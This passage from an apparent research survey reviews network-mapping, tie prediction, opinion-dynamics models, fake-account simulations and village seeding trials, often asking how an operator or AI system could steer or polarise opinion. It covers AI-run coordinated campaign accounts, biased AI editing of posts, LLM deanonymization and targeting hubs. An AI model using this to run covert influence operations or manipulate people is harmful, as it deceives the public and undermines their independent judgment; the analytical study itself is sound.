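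Breza and colleagues proposed asking five to eight of these questions in about 30 per cent of households, and running a quick census of everyone to learn who has each trait. They then fit a model in which the probability of a tie between households *i* and *j* is proportional to

exp(*ν<sub>i</sub>* + *ν<sub>j</sub>* + *ζ* · distance(*z<sub>i</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*)).

Here *ν* is a household's general tendency to form ties, *z* is its position in an imaginary social space, and *ζ* makes ties rarer as distance in that space grows. For households outside the sample, the researchers predict *ν* and *z* from the census. They then generate many networks from the fitted model and average the feature of interest, such as a household's centrality, across them.

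One study used full network maps of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, with nearly 16,500 households, to work out how residents would have answered a cheaper survey. Those answers could be used to estimate a variety of network features reasonably well. The study estimated that the cheaper survey would cost 70 to 80 per cent less than a full network survey.

The model can't fit every network. For example, four groups that all mix equally with one another would have to be equally far apart, which is impossible on a flat surface. More importantly for targeting, the model outputs only probabilities. An outsider can use them to identify households that probably have many ties, which is useful for spreading a message widely, but not to confirm that a certain villager knows a certain official.

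### Predicting ties from other ties

Link prediction estimates which pairs of people have a tie missing from the map or will form one later. Many methods count shared contacts. The Adamic–Adar score gives less weight to shared contacts who know many people, since two strangers can easily both know a celebrity.

Huang and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?*, compared shared-contact methods with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, at predicting which AI researchers would become co-authors. The model saw only each researcher's profile, including their institution, publication count and research topics. Huang and Kim measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair of co-authors above a randomly chosen pair who are not co-authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adamic–Adar, a shared-contact method, scored between 0.75 and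 0.83 across three periods from 2004 to 2023. The model scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on samples of 5,000 pairs. On smaller samples in which half the pairs were co-authors, it scored 0.60 to 0.66, while none of the shared-contact methods exceeded 0.54.

A model with a respectable AUROC can still produce a list of ties that is almost entirely wrong. In the earliest period, only 47 of the 5,000 pairs went on to collaborate. The model flagged 43 of them, but it also flagged at least 60 per cent of the other pairs, or about 3,000. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged pairs went on to collaborate, compared with about 1 in 100 pairs picked at random. The profiles also dated from 2024, so they contained information from after the collaborations began.

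About four in five new collaborations were between people with no co-author in common. Every method based on shared contacts gives these pairs a score of zero, so a language model could in principle help most with them. Huang and Kim report scores of 0.65 and 0.87 for such pairs, but each score is based on only one pair that did collaborate, and multiplying the two researchers' citation counts scored higher both times.

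### What language models infer from text

Two other studies tested whether language models could identify existing relationships. In *Synthia*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) removed names, mentions and replies from users' posts on the social network Bluesky, then had a language model turn each user's posts into a short life story. A second model judged from two of these stories whether one user followed the other. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini transcripts of 607 conversations and asked whether the speakers already knew each other, and if so how.

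| What the model had to infer | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow tie, users sampled at random (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) | 72% | about 50% |
| Follow tie, users from one dense community (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) | 59% | about 50% |
| Familiar or strangers (Guan and colleagues) | 67.7% | 72.7% |
| Type of relationship, familiar pairs only (Guan and colleagues) | 42.6% | 61.9% |

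The drop from 72 to 59 per cent on Bluesky suggests that the model mostly recognised shared interests. These help distinguish a birdwatcher from a football fan, but they are little help in telling which birdwatchers know each other, which an operator needs to know to find a path to one person. GPT-5 mini did identify some of the strangers, whereas always answering "familiar" would have identified none. The larger GPT-5.4 was no better, and its accuracy fell when it reasoned for longer. People also found the task hard. On a sample of 50 transcripts, human judges were right 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

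Language models are much better at inferring facts about one person. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o, on 208 real Reddit users. Comments in which users directly disclosed the answer were removed. Two of the methods inferred age and sex correctly 84.6 and 92.1 per cent of the time, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. The third scored only 57 per cent because it failed on many of the longest comment histories. On synthetic profiles with eight attributes, including income and occupation, all three scored between 86.7 and 88.7 per cent. Synthetic tests may overstate the models' accuracy. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that real activity is noisier and often unrelated to the attribute being inferred.

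Pseudonyms give less protection than they used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent with internet access re-identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. This could help an outsider link one person's separate accounts and combine the parts of the network visible from each.

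Personal attributes are also enough for some kinds of targeting. Sadler's method needs only coarse categories of people and the average spread from each category. But an outsider who knows someone's age and occupation still knows little about how easily that person changes their mind, which mattered more than hubs in the simulations by Watts and Dodds.

### Why a tie is not influence

Even a perfect map of ties would not show how much people influence each other. Friends tend to be alike (homophily), and similar people often do the same thing for separate reasons. Suppose half of a town cycles, half drives, and everyone's friends are in their own group. Each person decides alone whether to sign a petition for a cycle lane, and 80 per cent of cyclists and 20 per cent of drivers sign. On average, 68 per cent of a signer's friends will also have signed, compared with 32 per cent of a non-signer's.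 Signing would seem to have spread between friends, but an operator who targeted the cyclists with the most friends would gain no extra signatures through those friendships.

Being able to predict people's behaviour from their friends is weak evidence that the friends changed them. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of nearly 6,000 Twitter users. The accounts a user interacted with were generally the best guide to that user's behaviour, but several accounts with no such interaction could together predict it better than the user's strongest tie. Field experiments matter so much here because they can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to seed.

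Public activity can also point to the wrong people. *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* (Liu, Greene and colleagues, 2021) describes a small social media platform that the researchers built and 287 people used for five days. Most of them tried to sway opinion on topics such as genetically modified food, while 87 observers named the accounts that had influenced them most. An increase of one standard deviation in an account's views went with more than twice as many mentions by observers. Once the researchers took views into account, the numbers of posts, comments and likes an account had made added little or nothing to the prediction. Part of this is unsurprising, because observers couldn't name an account they had never seen, and feeling influenced is not the same as changing one's mind. Outsiders can usually count posts and likes, but they usually can't see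 who viewed what.

Network maps also go out of date. In Huang and Kim's study of AI researchers, only 23 to 29 per cent of co-author ties continued into the next period. Friendships presumably last longer, but a minister's staff can change overnight.

### What a platform or an assistant can see

Ou and colleagues note that privacy settings and unanswered surveys hide much of a network from outsiders. Platforms also restrict what even researchers may collect. A platform's owner does not face these limits, because it holds the list of ties and can record every view, the information that mattered most in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

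Conversations with a widely used AI assistant could reveal ties that don't appear on any platform, because people ask it to draft emails to their managers or advise them on quarrels with colleagues. Suppose a share *q* of people, spread randomly through a network, use the same assistant and reveal all their ties to it. The provider's records would cover 1 − (1 − *q*)² of all ties, because a tie is recorded if either person uses the assistant. That is 28 per cent of ties if 15 per cent of people use the assistant, and 75 per cent if half do. Real coverage would be lower because users mention only some of the people they know. The model itself would have access to far less of the network than the provider if it handled each user's conversations separately.

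The agent built by Lermen and colleagues also re-identified people who had been interviewed by an AI system, Anthropic Interviewer, using only the pseudonymous conversations. This shows that such conversations can reveal who is speaking, but not that they reveal whom the speaker knows. Guan and colleagues' study had poor results on transcripts, which is only partly reassuring on that point, because a user who asks for help with an email to "my boss" has already stated the relationship.

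## Models and simulations of steering opinion

In the cascade and threshold models, each person has either adopted an opinion or not. But opinions on issues such as gun control or immigration usually come in degrees and can shift in either direction. To study how far an outsider could steer these opinions, researchers use models that represent each person's opinion as a number, for example from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), that changes as the person hears from others.

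### Averaging the opinions of contacts

In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. If the network is connected, everyone ends up with the same opinion. Real networks rarely come close to that, as Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, point out. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounts for lasting disagreement by giving each person an innate opinion, which never changes and always enters the average. Opinions settle where

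*x* = *λWx* + (1 − *λ*)*s*.

Here *x* is the list of everyone's final opinions and *s* is the list of their innate opinions. *W* is a table of weights in which the entry *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each row adds up to 1. *Wx* is the list of average opinions that people hear from their contacts. People give weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, to what they hear and weight 1 − *λ* to their innate opinion. People ignore each other when *λ* is 0, and the model becomes the DeGroot model when *λ* is 1, because innate opinions then have no weight.

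Suppose Rosa listens equally to Sam and Tom, who listen only to her. Everyone's innate opinion starts at 0, and *λ* is 0.5. A campaign then raises Rosa's to 1. Sam and Tom each settle at half of Rosa's final opinion, *r*. Rosa settles at half of their average opinion plus half of her innate opinion, so *r* = 0.5 × 0.5*r* + 0.5, which gives *r* ≈ 0.67. The table compares this with a campaign that raises Sam's innate opinion instead.

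| Whose innate opinion rises by 1 | Rosa's final opinion | Sam's | Tom's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Sam | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Rosa is the better target because two people listen to her directly, while Sam reaches Tom only through her. Position in the network matters little when people hardly listen to each other, so her advantage grows with *λ*. When *λ* is 0.1, changing her mind moves the average by 0.36 and changing Sam's moves it by 0.32. When *λ* is 0.9, the figures are 0.49 and 0.25.

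In this model the effects of several targets add up, so changing both Rosa's and Sam's innate opinions moves the average by 0.72. An operator who could shift innate opinions would therefore only need to rank people by their individual influence and target the most influential first. In the cascade model, by contrast, the effects of two well-connected seeds can overlap because both reach the same followers.

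Rosa's advantage also depends on the assumption that she holds on to her innate opinion as firmly as Sam and Tom hold on to theirs. Gaitonde and colleagues set the weights differently. Each person's innate opinion has a weight of 1, and each tie has the same weight in both directions. If every tie also has a weight of 1, Rosa gives two thirds of her attention to her contacts, and Sam gives half of his. Raising any one person's innate opinion by 1 then raises the average by exactly one third, because Rosa's wider reach is offset by her contacts' stronger pull on her own opinion. Hubs are better targets in this kind of model only if they are less easily swayed per tie than people with few contacts.

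### People who never change their minds

A stubborn agent, or zealot, is one whose opinion stays fixed whatever others think. An automated account can easily fill this role because it can keep arguing indefinitely without changing its position.

If Sam always stays at 1, while Rosa and Tom have innate opinions of 0 and *λ* is 0.5, Rosa settles at 0.29 and Tom at 0.14. If Rosa is the one who stays at 1, Sam and Tom each settle at 0.5. But if the other two give no weight to their innate opinions (*λ* is 1), a single zealot eventually converts them both completely, whether it is Sam or Rosa. With *λ* still at 1, if Sam stays at 1 and Tom at 0, Rosa ends up halfway between them.

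These cases help to reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which a committed minority, once large enough, quickly converts everyone to its opinion. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* discusses zealots among the models of fragmentation, in which opinions stay divided. Zealots on one side can win over a population with no firm views, but they achieve much less against people with firm views or zealots on the other side, both of whom are common in most contested political issues.

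Choosing whom to turn into a zealot is harder than choosing whose innate opinion to shift, because the effects overlap. With *λ* at 0.5, fixing Rosa's opinion at 1 raises the average to 0.67, and fixing Sam's raises it to 0.48, but fixing both raises it only to 0.83. According to Gaitonde and colleagues, Gionis and co-authors had earlier proved that finding the best set in a problem of this kind is NP-hard. They had also proved that the problem is submodular, so the greedy method again reaches at least 63 per cent of the optimum.

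### Sowing discord

An operator may care more about setting people against each other than about what they believe. Gaitonde and colleagues studied an adversary with this aim. Everyone starts with an innate opinion of 0, and the adversary shifts these opinions up or down, but the squares of the shifts may add up to no more than a fixed limit, *R*². Opinions then settle by the Friedkin–Johnsen process. The researchers measure disagreement by squaring the difference between the final opinions of each connected pair, multiplying it by the weight of their tie, and adding up the results.

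The adversary faces a dilemma because people influence each other along the same ties along which they disagree. Total disagreement cannot exceed *R*²/4 in any network. The best use of the adversary's budget for shifting innate opinions depends on how much people listen to each other.

| Shifts along the line | Disagreement if each tie has a weight of 0.1 | Disagreement if each tie has a weight of 10 |
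|---|---|---|
| Up, down, up, down | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Up, up, down, down | 0.29 | 0.44 |

If people hardly listen to each other, the adversary does best by putting every pair of neighbours on opposite sides. If they listen a lot, neighbours talk each other out of their differences, so it works better to turn one half of the line against the other. In larger networks with strong influence, the best plan is roughly to find two groups with few ties between them and push them apart. The adversary needs to know where the groups divide, but not who the hubs are. A network in which everybody has equally strong ties to everybody else is the most resistant, by a related measure that also counts how widely opinions vary.

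If the adversary instead only wants to move opinions as far as possible from where they started, the best plan is to shift everyone by the same small amount. Gaitonde and colleagues conclude that the shape of the network "plays no role at all" in this case. This conclusion depends on ties having equal weight in both directions and on one large shift using more of the budget than many small ones. Under those conditions, an operator who can reach everybody cheaply does not need to know the network's structure.

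Gaitonde and colleagues also considered people who form opinions in one network, such as a social media platform, and meet those they disagree with in another, such as a workplace. The adversary usually gains power when the two networks differ, because the people who clash are no longer the people who moderate each other's views. The researchers also showed that a computer can efficiently find the best way for a defender to divide a limited amount of protection, such as media literacy training, among people in the network. The defender would need to know the network to do this, but a platform could give everyone basic protection without that knowledge.

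### An AI system that edits everyone's posts

A company whose AI system rewrites users' posts could come close to shifting everybody's opinion slightly, which would once have been impractical. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

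All the models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and abortion and less favourable to atheism. The shifts were only moderately correlated with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly (*r* = 0.41). On atheism, the shifts went against those opinions, so a test that only asks a model for its views could miss them.

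To see what such edits might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues added them to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the simplest version, a post that expresses opinion *x* appears to readers as

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion that the AI system treats as neutral and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. The system then acts like an extra contact whom everyone has and nobody sees, and whose opinion is always *ν*. No one has to choose seeds.

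The edits can have a larger effect on the population than on any single post. Let *b* be the average change that one round of editing makes to people's innate opinions. If everyone has the same *λ* and receives as much attention in total as they give, the average opinion eventually shifts by

*λb*/(1 − *λm*).

Suppose the average innate opinion is 0.4, *ν* is 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.7. One round of editing adds 0.04 to the average post. Readers move by 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 and write slightly more favourable posts, which the system edits again. Each further round adds 63 per cent as much as the one before, so the average opinion eventually rises by 0.076, nearly twice the original edit. With *λ* at 0.5 or below, the total rise is always smaller than the original edit, because people's innate opinions limit how far they move.

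Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a part of the Twitter network with about 80,000 users. They used the shifts they had measured from Gemma and let it edit the posts of 60 per cent of users. The average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off change. The effect was strongest when people gave little weight to their innate opinions and the two sides were almost equal in number. Even with a high multiple, the total shift may be small, since the one-off change may be tiny.

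The effect may be weaker in practice, because the simulated users who adopted the tool accepted every edit, and no other source of opinion, such as television, competed with the posts. The classifiers rated how favourable a text was, and these ratings may not match the text's effect on a reader. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform to measure the effect.

They did find evidence that a platform can control the direction of such a bias. The social network X has a feature that uses the language model Grok to explain posts. The researchers reproduced it from X's published instructions and applied it to 78 old posts about abortion, half of them pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the stance of pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed the instructions one at a time,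 they found that the bias was no longer statistically significant without a line that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". A single line in a prompt could therefore bias the explanations that every user of the feature reads, and an outsider would have had trouble tracing the cause if X had not published the prompt.

### Fake accounts in a crowded feed

Most operators do not own a platform and have to get users to follow their accounts. Truong and colleagues at Indiana University modeled this process, with messages competing for limited attention. They took a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts that had shared news links in 2017, each following about 180 others on average, and added roughly 500 fake accounts. At each step, an account either posts a new message or re-shares one from its feed, which holds only the 15 most recent messages. It is more likely to re-share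 a message that is appealing, new, and already popular with the accounts it follows. Genuine accounts post mostly high-quality messages, and fake accounts post only zero-quality ones. The researchers compared the average quality of messages in genuine users' feeds with the average in a network without fake accounts.

Infiltration, meaning getting genuine users to follow fake accounts, did the most harm. When each genuine user had a 10 per cent chance of following any given fake account, average quality fell to less than half of its normal level. The researchers tested two other tactics with that chance held at 1 per cent. Making every fake message as appealing as possible reduced quality to about 70 per cent of normal, and giving fake messages 64 times the normal exposure reduced it to slightly less than that. All three tactics together, with infiltration at 10 per cent, reduced it to 30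 per cent of normal.

Infiltration is more common in the model than the percentages suggest. With 500 fake accounts, an infiltration of 10 per cent means that the average user follows 50 of them, which is more than a fifth of the accounts they follow. Even at 1 per cent, the average user follows five, and fewer than one user in a hundred follows none. The ranking of tactics also depends on how heavily the researchers applied each one, and nobody knows whether getting the average user to follow 50 fake accounts would cost an operator more or less than posting 64 times as often.

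Using an earlier version of the model, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that quality dropped abruptly once users followed about 1 per cent of the fake accounts. Truong and colleagues, who used a real network and a different rule for what makes a message appealing, do not report such a threshold, so it would be unwise to assume that the 1 per cent figure applies to real platforms.

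Both versions of the model cast doubt on the value of targeting hubs. Truong and colleagues made users with more followers more likely to follow fake accounts, but kept the total number of such follows the same. Average quality was higher than when the followers were chosen at random, so targeting hubs did less harm. A hub's feed has room for only 15 messages, and a hub re-shares one message at a time. Once fake messages fill the feed, another fake contact adds nothing, whereas the same follow would have done more damage in an ordinary user's feed. Targeting users of one political leaning also reduced the harm, because fake messages crowded each other out within one cluster and left the rest of the network unaffected.

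This is weaker evidence against targeting hubs than it seems. The differences were significant only at high infiltration, when the hubs' feeds were saturated. Lou and colleagues found that below 1 per cent infiltration, targeting hubs was slightly more harmful than choosing users at random, especially if people mostly re-shared messages instead of writing new ones. An operator with a handful of accounts would be at this low level, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that targeting by attackers with limited resources needs more study. Their measure also counts every user's feed equally, but an operator might want to reach only the voters in one district or the staff of one ministry.

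### Why hubs were the best targets for a vaccine campaign

Fügenschuh and Fu (2023), in *Overcoming vaccine hesitancy by multiplex social network targeting*, reached the opposite conclusion about hubs. They simulated 2,500 people. A disease spreads between neighbours on a grid, while opinions about vaccination spread through a separate social network with hubs. At the start, 10 per cent support vaccination, 10 per cent oppose it and the rest are neutral. Supporters get vaccinated at the first opportunity, neutral people rarely do, and opponents never do. People revise their opinions by copying a random contact or following the majority or average of their contacts, but they accept an opposing view only a quarter of the time.

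In an example run, 54 per cent of the population caught the disease, compared with 87 per cent when the initial supporters were vaccinated but could not persuade anyone. Of nine ways of choosing the initial supporters, picking the biggest hubs led to the fewest infections, and picking people with high betweenness did almost as well. The worst choices were close-knit groups, such as a community within the social network or a block of coworkers, whose members directed much of their influence at people who already agreed.

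The results contrast with those of the Indiana model mostly because the researchers made different assumptions about the hubs. In the vaccine simulation, the chosen hubs already support vaccination when the process begins, so the result shows the effect of hubs that an operator has already won over. The Indiana model shows the effect of getting into hubs' feeds, because its hubs have only followed some fake accounts and still choose what to re-share from a mixed feed.

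Attention also works differently in the two models. Each person in the vaccine simulation has one opinion, which every contact can copy and which doesn't compete with other messages. A hub with 100 contacts therefore has 100 chances to persuade someone. The social network is also very sparse. People have two ties on average, and in networks built this way about two thirds of people have only one contact. If that contact is a hub, nobody else can influence them. Sparseness doesn't fully explain the advantage of seeding well-connected people, because this still worked better than seeding random people or coworkers when Fügenschuh and Fu raised the average to eight ties.

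The vaccine simulation is more relevant to an AI system that can persuade influential people, while the Indiana model is more relevant to one that runs many accounts and competes for space in people's feeds. Neither accounts for how hard it is to persuade a hub, who may well hear from many other campaigns.

### Language-model agents that coordinate

In all of these models, researchers write the rules for how people and accounts behave. A newer approach gives each simulated person a profile and lets a language model decide what they write. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study how AI-controlled accounts might work together. The simulated platform had 10 operator agents, tasked with promoting a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 ordinary agents with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of the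 ordinary agents leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. All 50 agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers compared three regimes. In one, the operators knew their goal but not who else shared it. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each regime ran three times, for 50 rounds.

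| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of interactions among operators (1 = everyone with everyone) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of what different operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
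| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasize that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning. This holds for how densely the operators interacted, where planning added nothing, but less well for the campaign's effect on others. Knowing teammates achieved about 60 per cent of joint planning's gain in re-shares by ordinary agents and about 40 per cent of its gain in hashtag use. The hashtag figures also varied so much between runs of the goal-only regime that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

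The cause of the coordination is also uncertain. Orlando and colleagues write that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions for coordination. The operators may therefore have coordinated partly because they were instructed to, and not just because they knew who their teammates were.

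Operators in the goal-only regime did not know their teammates but still directed 82 per cent of their re-shares to each other's posts, probably because they were all looking for posts that promoted the same candidate. If real AI agents behave like this, an investigator may find a tightly connected group of accounts that never messaged each other and had no central plan. In a group of only ten, however, operators quickly run out of new teammates to interact with, so the simulation can't show whether thousands of accounts would find each other as easily.

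The diversity of the ordinary agents who engaged with the operators stayed about the same across all three levels of coordination, as did the number of comments the operators received. Ordinary agents on the campaign's side adopted the hashtag quickly, over 80 per cent of them after seeing no more than ten posts, while opponents took much longer. Because opponents may use a hashtag to argue against the campaign, the simulation is better evidence about reach than about persuasion.

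### What simulated people cannot show about real ones

A language model that can write a convincing post in the voice of a 50-year-old conservative may not change its answers as such a person would. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed agents in networks, told each one what share of its contacts disagreed with it, and asked whether it would change its answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent of its contacts disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. The share needed also depended on whether the change was from yes to no or from no to yes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert explicitly make no claim about how humans behave.

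Such differences could reverse a conclusion about targeting. If an operator won over Ana in the five-person network, everyone else would follow her in a model where agents give way to a minority of their friends. In a model where agents change their minds only when at least 70 per cent of their friends disagree with them, Ben and Cara would keep their views, because only half of their friends would disagree.

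Even when agents hold longer conversations, the outcome can depend on the choice of language model as well as on the network. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied how strongly agents with the same opinion clustered together, and ran the debates with two language models. Opinions converged more easily when the two sides had many ties to each other, as they do in simpler opinion models. But the two language models behaved differently in comparable networks.

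Cau and colleagues note that language-model agents simulating people tend to agree too readily, avoid intense conflict, lean towards scientifically correct answers, and exaggerate how much people associate with others like themselves. Agents that agree too readily would make a campaign look more persuasive than it is, while agents that lean towards scientifically correct answers would make a false health rumour look less dangerous. Researchers can't assume that these errors cancel out, and newer models may have different ones.

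Mathematical models make their assumptions explicit. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also has some support from human experiments and real-world data, as Tsirtsis and colleagues note. But a model that describes how a group reaches a view through discussion may not describe how strangers respond to a campaign. The best target depends on the values of *λ* and the weights in *W*, which an outsider would have to estimate for each person and topic.

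Most of these simulations also leave out the ways real people defend themselves. The users in the Indiana model never unfollow an account, however bad its posts are. Nobody in the vaccine simulation distrusts a supporter who seems to be part of a campaign, and no journalist or platform investigates the operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. An operation that succeeds under these conditions might not last long enough to succeed among real people.

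An AI system that planned a campaign by testing it on simulated people would inherit the same errors. It could correct some of them by watching how real people responded and revising its plan, but only if it could distinguish its own effect from other influences on their opinions.

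## Field experiments on seeding through real social networks

Field trials use real people instead of simulated ones, and real people can ignore a message, forget it or pass it on. Most of the trials that compare ways of choosing seeds took place in villages in Honduras, India and Malawi, where researchers could visit nearly everyone. The researchers spread things such as vitamins, vaccination dates and a way of planting maize.

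### Why researchers randomise whole villages

In an ordinary trial, researchers treat some people at random and compare them with the rest. That comparison is biased if the treatment spreads from one group to the other. Suppose health workers advise half of the households in a village, and later 40 per cent of those households and 30 per cent of the others do what the workers recommend. The advice seems to have added 10 percentage points. But if the figure is only 10 per cent in a similar village that the workers never visited, the advice added 30 points among the households that received it and 20 among those that did not. A comparison within one village cannot measure that 20-point spillover.

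A method of choosing seeds applies to a whole network at once, so researchers usually assign one method to each village and measure outcomes for all its residents. Neighbours influence each other, so their choices are not independent evidence, and a trial with thousands of people may in effect have only a few dozen observations, one for each village.

### Hubs, nominated friends or random people

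Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared three ways of choosing seeds in 32 villages in rural Honduras, with 5,773 participants. They mapped each village's social network by asking residents to identify their spouses, siblings and friends in photographs. To keep the comparison between methods fair, they sorted the villages into eight groups of four with similar size, wealth and water purification habits, and randomised within each group.

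The researchers introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. The seeds were always about 5 per cent of participants, chosen by one of three methods: the people whom others named most often (the hubs), random people, or friends whom random people had nominated. The researchers randomly assigned villages to these methods separately for each product, with nine villages per method. On average, other villagers had named the hubs 2.2 times as often as the random seeds, and the nominated friends 1.4 times as often.

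Each seed received the product, instructions and four numbered tickets to give to friends or relatives in other households. Anyone given a ticket could exchange it at a local shop for the same product and four more tickets to give away. The numbers let the researchers trace who had given tickets to whom without relying on anyone's memory.

| Seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
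|---|---|---|
| Nominated friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random people | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Hubs | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Nominated friends did best with multivitamins and hubs did worst, and all three differences were statistically significant. The method made no detectable difference for chlorine. Kim and colleagues suggest that hubs did badly with vitamins because popular people tend to be friends with one another, so their tickets circulated within one part of the village. Chlorine may have been harder to spread by any method because villagers knew it as a laundry product and purifying water with it takes several steps. People may need encouragement from several others to take up a habit like that.

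The tickets also put hubs at a disadvantage because every seed had four, so a hub with 20 friends could give the product to no more people at first than someone with five friends could. The trial therefore measured whether people used the tickets that reached them, and left out much of the advantage hubs have in the cascade model, where they can reach more people. The trial is also weak evidence about longer chains. People redeemed first-wave tickets faster with nominated seeds than with random seeds, but the difference for second-wave tickets was too small to distinguish from chance.

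*Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (Chin, Eckles and Ugander, 2020) criticizes the significance tests for treating people in the same village as independent. If the village is the unit of analysis, the trial had at most 32 observations, and the advantage of nominated friends over random people is much less certain than it looks. Eight villages used nominated friends for one product and random people for the other, and in three of them the random seeds also happened to be more popular than the nominated friends.

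### When ties concentrate on a few people

Other trials of seeding hubs have also had mixed results. Hsiao and Christakis propose that this is partly because communities differ in how evenly friendships are distributed. They argue that if two villages have the same number of people and friendships, seeding hubs works less well in the one where a few people have most of the friendships, especially for behaviour that spreads by complex contagion.

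Hubs can limit the spread of a new habit, even though their extra ties would seem to help them reach more people. If the total number of ties is fixed, each tie to a hub leaves one fewer between ordinary villagers. A hub's followers then hear about the habit from the hub and hardly anyone else, so those who need a second or third example don't adopt it or pass it on.

In simulations of 100 people with an average of seven contacts each, anyone who wasn't a seed adopted once 15 per cent of their contacts had, so someone with six contacts needed one adopter among them and someone with seven needed two. When the ten best-connected people were the seeds, everyone ended up adopting if ties formed at random, but only slightly more than half did if ties were heavily concentrated on a few people. The shape of the network made much less difference when the seeds were chosen at random.

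The effect depends on the threshold. When people needed at least 30 per cent of their contacts to adopt the behaviour first, it did not spread in any of the networks. According to the regression that Hsiao and Christakis fitted to their simulations, concentration increases the advantage of hubs over random seeds when the threshold is below about 12 per cent and reduces it above that. An operator spreading gossip or a simple piece of news would therefore still want to seed the hubs in a community that a few people dominate.

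The researchers also returned to the 18 Honduran villages in which Kim's team had seeded hubs, nine for each product. Villagers redeemed fewer chlorine tickets where ties were more concentrated. For multivitamins the relationship was flat or slightly positive, and the positive slope came mainly from one village. This fits the theory if chlorine was the habit that needed more reinforcement. The evidence that it was comes from interviews before the trial and from chlorine's lower redemption rate, which could also mean that people wanted chlorine less. Nobody randomised how concentrated the ties were, and nine villages per product are too few to rule out other differences between villages as the explanation.

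The simulations also conflict with Kim's team's explanation that hubs failed because they were too close to one another. In the simulated networks, concentration made hubs less likely to know each other, and adoption was higher when hubs did know each other, because they could reinforce one another before the habit spread outwards. Among the villages that received vitamins, though, adoption tended to be lower where well-connected people mostly knew each other, as Kim's team would expect. Both explanations could be right, Kim's for things that spread through a single contact and the simulations' for habits that need several.

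### The 176-village trial

The largest trial of friendship-nomination targeting covered 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in western Honduras. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, varied how seeds were chosen and how many there were. They assigned each village a dosage (the share of households that health workers would visit) of 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. At each dosage, they selected households at random in half of the villages and by friendship nomination in the other half. This made 16 combinations with 11 villages each, although the two methods are identical when workers visit nobody or everybody.

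Community health workers then visited 3,632 households monthly for 22 months to counsel them about pregnancy, birth and the care of young children. Separate teams, who did not know which households had received visits, surveyed all participants before the programme and two years later. They measured 117 outcomes, of which 68 concerned knowledge, five attitudes and 44 practices. The researchers defined spillover strictly as the effect of treating some households on the outcomes of untreated ones.

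The study compared the methods by the share of households that workers had to visit to do about as well as visiting all of them. In villages where workers visited every household, for example, 95.1 per cent of people believed that a father should accompany the mother to prenatal care. The figure was 94.4 per cent when workers visited a random 39 per cent of households, and 94.2 per cent when they visited 32 per cent chosen by nomination. Nomination therefore reduced the share of households that workers had to visit by 7 percentage points.

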